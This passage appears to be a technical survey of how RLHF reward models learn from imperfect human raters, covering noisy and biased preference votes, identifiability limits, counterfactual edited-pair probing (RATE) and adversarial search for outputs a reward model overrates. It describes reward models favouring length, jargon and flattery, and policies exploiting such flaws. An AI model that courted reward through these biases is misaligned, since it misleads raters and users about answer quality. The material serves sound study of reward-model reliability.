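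In mathematics, software can sometimes replace the rater. If a proof that raters cannot judge is written in a formal language, a proof checker can verify each step. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but this is usually much easier than checking the whole proof.

### Help from AI-written critiques

An AI system can also point out problems and leave the decision to the rater. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this in *EduPanel* with 12 people who had degrees and teaching experience. The participants scored 12 teaching videos on a five-point scale for ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Then they saw an AI judge's scores and reasons and could revise their own scores.

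The AI judge's clearest benefit came on a biology video. The narrator said that a cell copies its DNA during prophase I, an early stage of the division that produces eggs and sperm. The cell actually does this before it starts to divide. The AI judge identified the error, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

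The average benefit was smaller. On scores where the researchers had shown the experts the AI's real output, the experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. But a researcher had set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, which favours the AI. Against references based only on the experts' unaided scores, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No comparison group revised its scores without AI help, so some of this gain may come from scoring a second time.

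Agreement among the experts also rose, from 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues regard this as independent evidence that the AI helped the experts judge more consistently, but people who all move towards the same AI score will agree more whether that score is right or wrong.

The researchers changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points to find out whether experts would notice bad advice. Their analysis covers 26 of these errors, all of which a viewer could verify from the video without outside knowledge. The experts knew the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

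They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism (51% versus 40%). Even when the planted score was four points off, at the opposite end of the scale from the AI's real score, they objected only 55% of the time.

People may do better or worse on errors that arise naturally than on errors introduced deliberately. Wen and colleagues found that an automatic detector was nearly perfect at recognising bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on the errors that remained after ordinary RLHF.

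The experts in the video study usually kept their own scores, revising 21% after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. This protected them from most of the bad advice but also limited what they gained from the good advice. They had judged every video alone before seeing the AI's assessment. A developer could save time by showing raters the critique from the start, but the raters would then have no score of their own to compare it with and might be easier to mislead.

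## What stays unlearned when answers are missing or wrong

When a rater can't answer a question properly, the learner may get no answer, a randomly wrong answer, or one that is wrong in a predictable direction. Each harms learning differently, and collecting more votes fixes only some of the harm.

### Comparisons that do not connect

Suppose raters compare reply A only with B, and reply C only with D. With enough votes, the developer can learn the reward differences r(A) − r(B) and r(C) − r(D) very precisely. But adding 100 to the rewards of both C and D changes neither difference, so the votes don't show whether C is better than A. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that ranking a whole set of separate items requires a chain of comparisons from any item to any other.

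A reward model can sometimes do without a chain of comparisons linking two replies, because it scores replies by features they share. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives an example with four items and two features. Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity. A has neither, B has both, C is only brief and D is only accurate. If B beats A by 3, the two features together are worth 3. If D beats C by 1, accuracy is worth 1 more than brevity. Accuracy is therefore worth 2 and brevity 1, so D is better than A by 2, although nobody compared them.

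This fails if C and D share a feature that A and B lack. Suppose C and D are both synthetic, and being synthetic changes a reply's value by t. Their rewards are 1 + t and 2 + t, so t cancels out when raters compare C with D. Both are better than B if t is 5 and worse than A if t is −5. The reward model will still score all four replies, but its ranking of synthetic replies against ordinary ones depends on how the network happens to generalise.

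Raters usually compare two replies to the same prompt, so comparisons don't connect different prompts either. *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that adding a constant to the rewards of all replies to one prompt leaves every predicted vote unchanged. This is mostly harmless, because a chatbot chooses between replies, not prompts. It matters more when no comparisons connect ordinary and unusual replies to the same prompt, since training makes the policy choose between those.

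Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study what remains unknown about a reward function even with infinite data. They call a reward partially identifiable if several reward functions would produce the same data. The ambiguity is harmless if those functions all lead to the same best behaviour.

Comparisons of whole trajectories with Bradley–Terry errors provably leave two parts of the reward undetermined. The first is any set of adjustments that adds the same total to every trajectory, such as a bonus for entering a room, offset by a later penalty. The second is the reward for anything the agent cannot reach. Neither affects the best behaviour in the environment where the comparisons were made. But this guarantee doesn't hold if the developer uses the reward in an environment where the agent can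 reach very different states, and the reward there depends mostly on how the learning algorithm generalises. A similar problem arises when a policy drifts far from the outputs raters saw.

Skalse and colleagues also find that a rater who never makes mistakes reveals less than one who makes Bradley–Terry errors. Suppose a perfect rater ranks three outcomes from worst to best. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 fit her ranking, and so do 0, 2 and 3. An even gamble between the worst and best outcomes is worth 1.5, so it is better than the middle outcome under the first set of rewards and worse under the second. Her ranking therefore can't settle whether to choose the gamble or the middle outcome. A rater who errs more often when two outcomes are close in reward also reveals the sizes of the gaps, through how often she errs.

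Unanimous votes cause a similar problem. If the true gap is 2, three raters will all choose A about 68% of the time. When they do, the best-fitting gap for that pair alone is infinite. Developers can avoid this by penalizing large rewards, but Li and Xu point out that the strength of the penalty then largely determines the size of the estimate.

### Random errors

Because the learner infers the size of a gap from the error rate, errors with any other cause distort it. Suppose 90% of raters truly prefer A, which corresponds to a gap of ln 9, or about 2.20. If a random 20% of votes flip, A keeps 80% of its own votes and gains 20% of B's:

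0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The fitted gap is ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. Larger gaps shrink even more.

| True gap | A's share of votes without errors | A's share with 20% flipped | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 80% | 1.39 |

A is still ahead in every row, but the developer needs roughly three times as many votes to confirm it. If she knows the flip rate, she can also recover the original 0.9 by calculating (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6.

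The order is less reliable for items that raters never compared directly. Suppose raters compare A with Z, B with C, C with D, and D with Z, but never A with B. A is better than Z by 4, and each of the other three gaps is 1.1, so B is better than Z by 3.3 and A is better than B. If 20% of votes are flipped, the fitted gap between A and Z shrinks to 1.32. Each 1.1 gap shrinks only to 0.62, which puts B 1.86 above Z and therefore above A.

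*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank outputs correctly. That is enough for picking the best of several replies, but reinforcement learning raises the average reward, so the size of the differences between rewards also matters. In the table, a gap of 8 looks almost the same as a gap of 4, so training on these rewards does little to make a policy avoid a disastrous output more carefully than a bad one.

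### Error rates that depend on the question

Raters make more mistakes on some questions than on others. Suppose politeness is worth 1 and soundness 3. Raters judge politeness without extra errors, but they often can't tell whether an argument is sound, so 30% of their votes on soundness flip. The fitted value of politeness stays at 1, but the share of correct votes on soundness falls from 95% to 68%, which lowers the fitted value of soundness from 3 to 0.76.

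Now the policy has to choose between a polite, unsound reply and a blunt, sound one. The sound reply is truly better by 2, but the reward model scores the polite one higher by 0.24. The errors were random and none favoured politeness, but they were more common on one kind of question.

Correcting for an average error rate doesn't help. If the developer assumes that 15% of all votes flip, she gets 1.59 for politeness and 1.15 for soundness, so the polite reply still scores higher. More votes would only make these wrong values more precise. Wu's experiment, in which the damage depended on which labels were flipped, is consistent with this.

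Liu and colleagues describe a common model of rater differences that gives each rater a single reliability score for all questions. One score can't represent a rater who judges tone well but proofs badly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) instead lets the probability of an error depend on the item. The paper shows that a model trained in the usual way learns to reproduce the errors, especially on items where they are common.

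*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) estimates how rationally a rater is likely to have judged each comparison and weights the vote accordingly. In robotics, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) identifies which features a person's earlier teaching left unclear and asks about those. Both need a way to locate errors, which the vote share on a single pair does not provide. A 74% share is consistent with a reward gap of 2.20 and 20% of votes flipped, or with a gap of 1.05 and none flipped.

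### Errors in one direction

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists verbosity bias, in which longer answers look more helpful, among the common errors in preference data. Suppose raters compare a short correct answer with a long wrong one, and the correct answer is better by 2. Among raters who can check, 88% choose it. Those who can't check go by length, and only 10% of them choose it. If 40% of raters can check, the correct answer gets

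0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.41

so it loses, with a fitted gap of −0.36. After 100 votes, the developer can't yet be sure which answer is ahead. After 10,000, she can be confident in the wrong conclusion.

If the raters who can't check guessed evenly instead, the correct answer would get 65% of the votes. It would win as long as some raters could check. With the bias towards length, it wins only if more than 51% of raters can check.

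Training then amplifies the bias. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as a mixture of true acceptability q and a spurious feature s:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Suppose α is 0.7. People would accept reply A 90% of the time and reply B 50% of the time, but only B has the spurious feature. A's reward is then 0.63 and B's is 0.65. A policy that starts out giving each reply half the time would have a true acceptance rate of 70%.

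The usual form of RLHF multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(r/λ), where r is the learned reward. A smaller λ means more aggressive optimisation, which magnifies small differences in reward. B's learned reward is only 0.02 higher, so with λ = 1 the policy chooses B 50.5% of the time and almost nothing changes. With λ = 0.01, it chooses B 88% of the time, and the true acceptance rate falls to 55%.

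### How accurate the model of the rater must be

A developer will never have a perfect model of how people answer. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how much a small error in that model matters. They study demonstrations, in which a person performs a task and the learner infers what she wants.

Their first result is that when actions can vary continuously, a person may differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount and still cause a very large error in the inferred reward. In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and people with a higher hidden parameter tend to pick higher numbers. If someone picks 0.9, the learner infers a high parameter. But suppose people with a parameter below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the learner assumes to pick a number extremely close to 0.9.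 If that range is narrow enough, this barely changes their overall behaviour, but a choice of 0.9 now points to a parameter below 0.001, while the learner still infers a high one.

Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since the example places the odd habit exactly where the learner happens to have data. Their second result assumes that people's choices change more smoothly. Roughly, once an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter increases, it can't become more attractive again as the parameter increases further. They then prove that

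average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how much people's real choices differ from the assumed ones, and c measures how strongly choices depend on the reward. Halving the divergence halves the maximum error.

They tested this on simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how the world works, or were still learning the task. They also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell as the researchers changed their assumed model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards an imitation of these people.

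This is good evidence that better models of people help, but the conditions were favourable. Each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. The proof also requires every choice to give some information about every unknown part of the reward. Comparing a polite reply with a blunt one gives no information about the value of soundness, so the bound as stated does not cover reward models with many features.

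Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks towards a poor reward because she can't see a better one further away. A learner that assumes she sees both infers that she doesn't much mind which one she gets. A learner that accurately modelled how far she could see would not make this mistake. Similarly, a learner that accurately modelled when raters judge by length could discount those votes.

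*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives exact conditions under which a learner can tolerate errors in its model of human behaviour. It concludes that nobody can realistically remove all ambiguity and misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds a second preference model, which does not assume Bradley–Terry, to reduce the variance of the main estimate. This makes better use of limited data, but if both models learn from raters who favour length, lower variance will not remove that preference.

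### "I don't know" compared with a wrong answer

After Lang and Baum's failure with handwritten digits, Angluin and colleagues worked out what a learner can still achieve with an imperfect teacher. In their first model, the teacher sometimes says "I don't know" instead of giving the correct answer. In their second, the teacher sometimes gives a wrong answer without warning. An adversary chooses which items get the bad answers, up to a fixed limit. Repeating a question always produces the same answer, so the learner can't find errors by asking again.

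A learner can work out some rules even when the teacher can't answer every question. Suppose the rule is of the form "a reply is acceptable if it is accurate and polite", and the learner doesn't know which of n possible attributes it requires. If the teacher says "I don't know" ℓ times, the learner needs at most nℓ + n + 1 questions. With 20 attributes, that is at most 21 questions if the teacher can always answer and at most 121 if she says "I don't know" five times. The learned rule is correct on every item except possibly those she couldn't judge.

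To handle wrong answers, Angluin and colleagues also allow equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a complete rule and the teacher either confirms it or names an item it gets wrong. If the teacher always answers these queries correctly, learners can still efficiently identify several classes of rule, including decision trees and finite automata, despite a limited number of wrong answers to other queries.

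When equivalence queries are available, wrong answers are provably at least as hard to deal with as omissions. A learner can replace every "I don't know" with an arbitrary yes or no, then run any algorithm that copes with wrong answers. The proof does not settle whether the reverse holds, but for at least one class of rules, wrong answers make the number of questions grow much faster than omissions do.

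Suppose the learner is testing whether acceptable replies need an illustration. It removes the illustration from a good reply and asks the teacher whether the result is acceptable. If she wrongly says no, the learner may conclude that illustrations are necessary and stop testing. If she says "I don't know", the learner can try another reply without an illustration, and one clear "yes" is then enough to rule out the requirement.

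If the rater had answered "I don't know" for the blends between a 5 and a 7, the learner would have placed the boundary somewhere between 0.52 and 0.72, instead of treating a guess as accurate to one part in a thousand. The boundary's exact location would still have been unknown.

Raters also provide less information if they guess when they don't know the answer than if they decline to respond. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and raters know the correct one 80% of the time. If they decline the rest of the time, each response provides 0.8 bits on average. If they guess instead, 10% of the answers are wrong, and each provides only 0.53 bits on average, even if the learner knows the error rate.

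In the example with the long wrong answer, only the 40% of raters who can check would vote if there were a decline button. The developer would have fewer votes, but the fitted gap would be about 2 in favour of the correct answer, instead of −0.36. This assumes that people decline only because they can't check, not because of which answer is correct. If everyone declines, no votes connect the two answers, and the developer has to rely on generalisation again.

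Declining to answer can even be informative. In *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016) study people who may both make errors and abstain, and their algorithm uses the abstentions. If people mostly abstain near a decision boundary, for instance, a cluster of abstentions helps locate it.

### Unreliable answers near a boundary

In *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries* (1997, first appeared in 1995), Blum, Chalasani and colleagues assume instead that the teacher may be wrong about items near the boundary between two classes but answers correctly elsewhere. They reason that learning can still succeed because typical examples don't come from the boundary region.

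An algorithm by Baum can be extended to learn a region bounded by two flat surfaces, even when answers near the surfaces are wrong. There are also algorithms for several kinds of logical rule. *Learning from incomplete boundary queries using split graphs and hypergraphs* (1997) shows that a learner can efficiently identify simple threshold rules, such as "at least three of these five attributes", when the teacher says "I don't know" near the boundary.

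### Assumptions that fail for text

These guarantees don't carry over directly to reward models of text. Blum and colleagues assume that errors occur near the boundary, which for comparisons would mean near-ties. But raters may also be wrong when comparing a sound proof with a worthless one, which differ greatly in value. Training also moves the policy towards outputs that raters misjudge, and active learning often selects questions close to the boundary, so typical examples don't stay away from the difficult region.

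Angluin and colleagues limit the number of bad answers, but a bias towards length can affect every comparison that raters can't check. Their equivalence queries also have no practical counterpart, because nobody can check a reward model's scores for all possible texts and either confirm them or reliably point out a mistake.

Li and Xu assume that the developer knows the relevant features, that some weighting of them describes the rater correctly, and that votes are independent. But a reward model for text has to learn both the features and their weights from the votes, and raters who share a habit make the same errors, so their votes aren't independent. Fang and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry model also can't represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because it requires a single consistent ranking.

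An "I don't know" button helps only if raters doubt their judgment when they should. The experts who accepted the error in the biology video might not have pressed it.

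## Edited pairs as a test of reward models

If raters chose the longer answer when they couldn't check the answers, the reward model has probably learned to favour length. Its developer can test this by making an answer longer without changing anything else and seeing whether the score rises. Researchers call this counterfactual probing because it compares an answer's actual score with the score it would have had if it had been longer.

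Averages from existing data can't show whether a reward model favors length itself, because longer answers may also tend to be more accurate. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) call comparing such averages the naive method. An edited pair separates length from accuracy if the edit changes only length. Writing thousands of edits by hand is slow, so researchers usually tell a language model to make the answer longer and change nothing else.

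### Rewriting twice

Language models rarely follow that instruction. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used, nearly always corrected typos, whichever attribute it was supposed to change. Suppose a negative film review full of typos scores 1.0, and the language model rewrites it twice.

| Version | Tone | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Many | 1.0 |
| Rewrite | Positive | None | 1.4 |
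| Rewrite of the rewrite | Negative | None | 1.3 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that a positive tone is worth 0.4, but the rewrite also has better spelling. RATE instead compares the two rewrites, which both have clean spelling, so the difference of 0.1 reflects tone alone. The other 0.3 came from correcting the typos.

Reber and colleagues give a real example in which the attribute, whether a review starts with a vowel, should be irrelevant. A misspelled review beginning "It wsa great" scored −7.6. A rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6, and so did a second rewrite that began with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites shows no effect.

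RATE rewrites each answer twice. If the answer has the attribute, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it; otherwise the order is reversed. RATE then subtracts the score of the rewrite without the attribute from the score of the rewrite with it, and averages the differences over many answers. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

The researchers tested RATE in cases where they knew roughly what the result should be. In reviews that began with a vowel, they misspelled more and more of the words. The naive and single-rewrite estimates of the vowel's effect fell further below zero, while RATE's stayed close to zero. In another test, they replaced the reward model with a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, whose output should not depend on length. When they made the long reviews in the data increasingly positive, only RATE's estimate was unaffected.

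For real reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of length than the naive method did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how people measured it. One reward model, designed partly to remove another's length bias, improved less than the naive comparison implied.

### When the errors do not cancel

The proof that RATE works needs two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be as likely to leave clean spelling when it makes a review positive as when it makes one negative. The second is that the unintended changes have a separate, additive effect on the score:

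score = value of the attribute and of everything the rewriter leaves alone + value of the unintended changes

Subtracting one rewritten version's score from the other's then leaves the value of the attribute, plus the difference between two sets of unintended changes. The two sets have the same average value, so they cancel over many answers, though not necessarily in any single pair. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, which show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate.

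One of the paper's samples violates the first assumption. GPT-4o made a reply about a criminal justice degree more negative by changing what the degree is "able to" do into what it is "unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the original meaning. Only the negative version had a different meaning, so rewriting twice could not separate the effect of that change on the score from the effect of tone.

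The assumption can also fail if a rewriter's habitual changes add up. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models paraphrase scientific findings. The models changed how certain the finding sounded in 37.5% to 64% of cases, and most models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. Instructing the models to preserve certainty made strengthening and weakening about equally common, but about 40% of the paraphrases still changed how certain the finding sounded.

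For the scientific findings, most of the shift came in the first paraphrase. That would do RATE little harm, because both rewritten versions would share the shift. For sentences from radiology reports, the shift kept growing with further paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of these sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

Suppose the same thing happens when a model rewrites for tone, and each rewrite adds confidence that raises the reward model's score by 0.2. If an answer started out negative, its positive version has been rewritten once and its negative version twice, so RATE understates the value of a positive tone by 0.2. If the answer started out positive, RATE overstates the value by 0.2. The errors cancel only if the data set contains equal numbers of originally positive and originally negative answers.

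The second assumption fails when a reward model responds to an attribute only in some kinds of text. For example, a positive tone might raise the score of a clean review by 0.5 but have no effect on the score of one full of typos. If the original review is full of typos, RATE still compares two clean versions and estimates an effect of 0.5, although tone had no effect on the original's score.

Some attributes also don't apply to some texts. When GPT-4o was told to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by eye and used only data sets where the attribute made sense for every text. They acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective.

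*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) deals with the rewriter's habits differently, by training a network to represent named attributes, such as length and confidence, separately from the changes that all rewrites share. This is meant to stop the network from mistaking the rewriter's style for one of the named attributes.

### Edits that flip a preference

RATE estimates an average effect, but a developer may want to know why a reward model preferred one particular answer to another. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, make small edits to the answers in a pair along 15 attributes and record which edits flip the preference.

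Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 1.6. Taking the technical terms out of A lowers its score to 1.5, so B wins. Shortening A lowers its score only to 1.8, so A still wins. The preference for A therefore depended on its technical terms but not on its length. An attribute can also affect the score without changing which answer wins. If B had scored 1.0, A would have won after either edit.

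*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a test that strengthens a behaviour in the lower-scoring answer and weakens it in the higher-scoring one. If both scores move as expected, the reward model is more likely to be responding to that behaviour.

Neither method shows whether the reward model's preference is correct. If technical terms raise the score, the model may be biased, or it may have learned what people like. Somebody has to judge the edited pair, and Jiang and colleagues leave that judgment to future work.

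### Asking people about the same pairs

RATE's guarantee applies to the scores of a reward model, which reads each answer separately and gives it a number. Reber and colleagues note that their results extend to a function that compares two answers, so in principle they could cover a human rater. But the rater's preferences would also have to be additive, meaning that her reaction to jargon, for instance, could not depend on what else differs between the two answers. She also sees one pair at a time, so she may react to an error by the rewriter that would cancel out only over many pairs.

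*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gave the same edited pairs to reward models and to people. It studied length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (here, agreeing with the user too much) and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to exaggerate the attribute, and then rewrote that version to reduce the attribute. The two rewrites formed the pair, as in RATE.

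Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For four of the attributes, the judges were paid online participants who picked a version or "Tie" and explained their choice. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, so three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves.

The two versions often differed in more than the named attribute. In the paper's example for length, the short answer says in ten words that exercise helps the heart, muscles and stress. The long one also recommends jogging or cycling for 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol and says only that people "may experience" benefits. A rater who prefers the short answer may dislike the long one's length, technical words or hedging. To undo vagueness, GPT-4o had to go into more depth on one aspect of the answer, so those pairs also differed in content.

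The published instruction for undoing list formatting is identical to the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying mistake in the appendix. If GPT-4o actually received that instruction, both versions in a structure pair may have been lists.

The four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, differed from the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%. Three AI judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose the more flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

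### How much the raters agreed

These comparisons treat the majority verdict as correct, so they depend on how reliable that verdict is. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement after removing pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split. They count a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3, so readers can work out from the averages how many verdicts were unanimous.

| Attribute | Pairs with a verdict | Reported agreement | Unanimous verdicts |
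|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness (judged by the researchers) | 98 | 85.7% | 56 (57%) |
| Structure | 95 | 80.7% | 40 (42%) |
| Jargon | 91 | 77.3% | 29 (32%) |
| Sycophancy | 85 | 74.1% | 19 (22%) |
| Length | 89 | 71.9% | 14 (16%) |

Three raters guessing between two responses would be unanimous a quarter of the time, which gives an agreement score of 75%, or slightly less if some of them chose "Tie" at random. Agreement on sycophancy and length was therefore about what guessing would produce.

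When the two versions differed in length, the majority chose the shorter one in about two thirds of the pairs. This suggests that people slightly prefer shorter answers, but the majority vote on any particular pair is unreliable. A reward model that always preferred the shorter version would have learned the general preference correctly and would still disagree with the majority on about a third of the pairs.

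On sycophancy, the raters neither leaned one way overall nor agreed on particular pairs. Any reward model would disagree with random verdicts about half the time, so the 40.6% disagreement found for this attribute is weak evidence about the reward models. The raters may still have had real preferences, since the votes would look the same if half of them liked answers that agreed with them and half found such answers irritating. Asking the same people again could show whether their votes were random or reflected stable preferences, but the study reports no repeated judgments.

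### Whether isolating a feature changes people's answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 ordinary comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. In the edited pairs, the version with more jargon won only 20.9% of the time.

The difference for structure was in the opposite direction. The structured answer won 65.5% of the time in the ordinary data, but in the edited pairs people favoured it about as often as the reward models did, which was 89.5% of the time. People's preferences on length, sycophancy and vagueness were much the same in both kinds of data.

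The researchers suggest that a feature may be more noticeable in an edited pair, where little else differs. Two ordinary answers differ in many ways, and a rater may never notice that one has more technical terms.

The Bradley–Terry model gives a feature the same value wherever it occurs, so its predictions would be wrong if raters reacted to jargon more strongly in edited pairs than in ordinary comparisons. Suppose 79% of individual votes in edited pairs go to the plain version, which implies that jargon lowers an answer's score by 1.3. Suppose also that one ordinary answer scores 2 higher than another, and the same jargon is added to the better one. The model predicts that its lead shrinks to 0.7 and its share of the votes falls from 88% to 67%. If raters comparing ordinary answers mostly overlook jargon, its actual share will stay near 88%. The votes on edited pairs would then show how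 people react when a comparison draws their attention to jargon, but chatbot users usually see only one answer.

Salience is one of several possible explanations. In ordinary data, answers with more jargon may also be more expert, so raters may have chosen them for their content. The edited pairs would then better estimate what people think of jargon itself. The edits may also have been stronger than what people usually see. One illustration changes "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" to "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", and people could easily like a few technical terms but dislike a paragraph of them. The raters and questions also differed. To separate these explanations, the same raters would have to judge the same edits both on their own and in answers that also differ in other ways.

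*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports on pairs of answers that were identical except for a marker added to one of them, such as an appeal to authority. No language model had rewritten the text, so there were no rewriting errors to correct. Three computer science graduates rated 250 pairs for each of four kinds of marker. On average, their ratings stayed within 0.3 points of "equivalent" on a five-point scale, although the same markers had lowered an AI judge's scores. But they were rating qualities such as factual consistency and completeness, so they may have noticed the markers and deliberately ignored them.

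### Retraining on edited answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used edits to correct the reward models. They took existing comparisons in which neither answer showed the unwanted attribute, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner as the preferred one. No rater judged the new pairs. They used 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each attribute, and added some ordinary comparisons for two of the attributes, structure and jargon. Other researchers have also trained reward models on edited pairs.

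Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on the original RewardBench test hardly changed. Almost all of the improvement came from two attributes, with disagreement falling by 17.0 percentage points for jargon and by 22.7 for vagueness, where the researchers gave the verdicts themselves. The 3.4-point fall for length could easily be chance.

Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. These changes could also be chance, but the rise for structure has a plausible cause. The training labels rank the winner above the losing answer even after structure is added to the losing answer, while people in the study usually preferred the structured version. The reward models already favoured structure about as often as people did, so training them against it moved them away from people's preferences.

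Retraining on length, jargon and vagueness together also worked fairly well. Before retraining, the reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, and afterward in 45.2%. For jargon, the rate fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human figure. RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9%.

A reward model that does better on edited pairs may not produce a better chatbot. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth (2026) penalised length while training a policy. The answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Lamparth proves that a correction that works and one that redirects the policy towards another flaw can get identical scores on a fixed set of test answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy with their corrected reward models, so they could not check whether this would happen.

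### Polished rewrites and small differences

People also react to the polish that a language model adds, and a single rewrite adds it to only one text in a pair. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people who had described a personal conflict online and asked whether they were in the wrong. Each pair contained an original reply and a rewrite that engaged more with the person's point of view, and both told the person that they were in the wrong. The 200 participants rated each reply on a seven-point scale.

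The rewrite scored 1.50 points higher on average when a human had written the original, but only 0.13 points higher when a language model had. The model-written originals were already more receptive, which could explain much of the difference, since the rewrite mattered less to participants when the original was receptive. But Isley and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may also have been more fluent. This would mainly favor rewrites of human comments, because model-written originals already have a language model's polish.

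Other evidence suggests that polish matters. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people who compared scientific texts with language-model rewrites tended to prefer the rewrites for clarity and excitement, although some clearly preferred the human versions. Isley and colleagues could have controlled for polish by having the language model turn each receptive rewrite back into a blunt reply, then asking people to compare the two rewrites.

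A smaller edit leaves less room for unintended changes but makes the pair harder to judge. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), people read an original post and two rewrites, and chose the rewrite that sounded more like the original writer. They agreed more often when the two rewrites differed more in style, though the correlation was weak (0.17).

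Ties on edited pairs are also hard to interpret. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), two evaluators compared pairs of answers, one with factual errors inserted by a language model and the other with errors inserted by an expert, and chose the answer whose errors better matched the intended severity. They called 85% of the pairs ties. The paper takes this as evidence that the language model's edits can usually stand in for the expert's. But the evaluators may have been unable to tell which answer was the better match, and the paper cites earlier work that found systematic differences between model-made and human errors.

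## Adversarial testing and who judges the failures

An edited pair can show whether a reward model favours long answers, but only if somebody thought to test for length. In adversarial testing, developers look for flaws that nobody suspects by searching for bad outputs that the reward model scores highly. If they then retrain the reward model to rank those outputs low, the process is called adversarial training.

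A high score alone doesn't show that the reward model is wrong, because the output may be good. Someone or something else has to judge it. When ReQueST searched for behaviour with a high predicted reward, a user labelled each result. In 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues suggested searching for outputs on which a reward model and human annotators disagree, but did not build such a system. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) think that relying on annotators this way would be expensive and difficult, so in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* they use a second reward model instead.

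### A second reward model as judge

Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers that one reward model (the target) scores highly and another scores very low. Both sets of scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the target scores an answer higher than the average ordinary answer to the same prompt, the answer earns

target's score − λ × second model's score

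and otherwise it gets a heavy penalty. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. The table shows three possible answers with λ = 10 and a threshold of 0.

| Answer | Target's score | Second model's score | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models score it highly | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 − 15 = −13.5 |
| Both models score it low | −2 | −2 | Heavy penalty |
| Only the target scores it highly | 1.5 | −2 | 1.5 + 20 = 21.5 |

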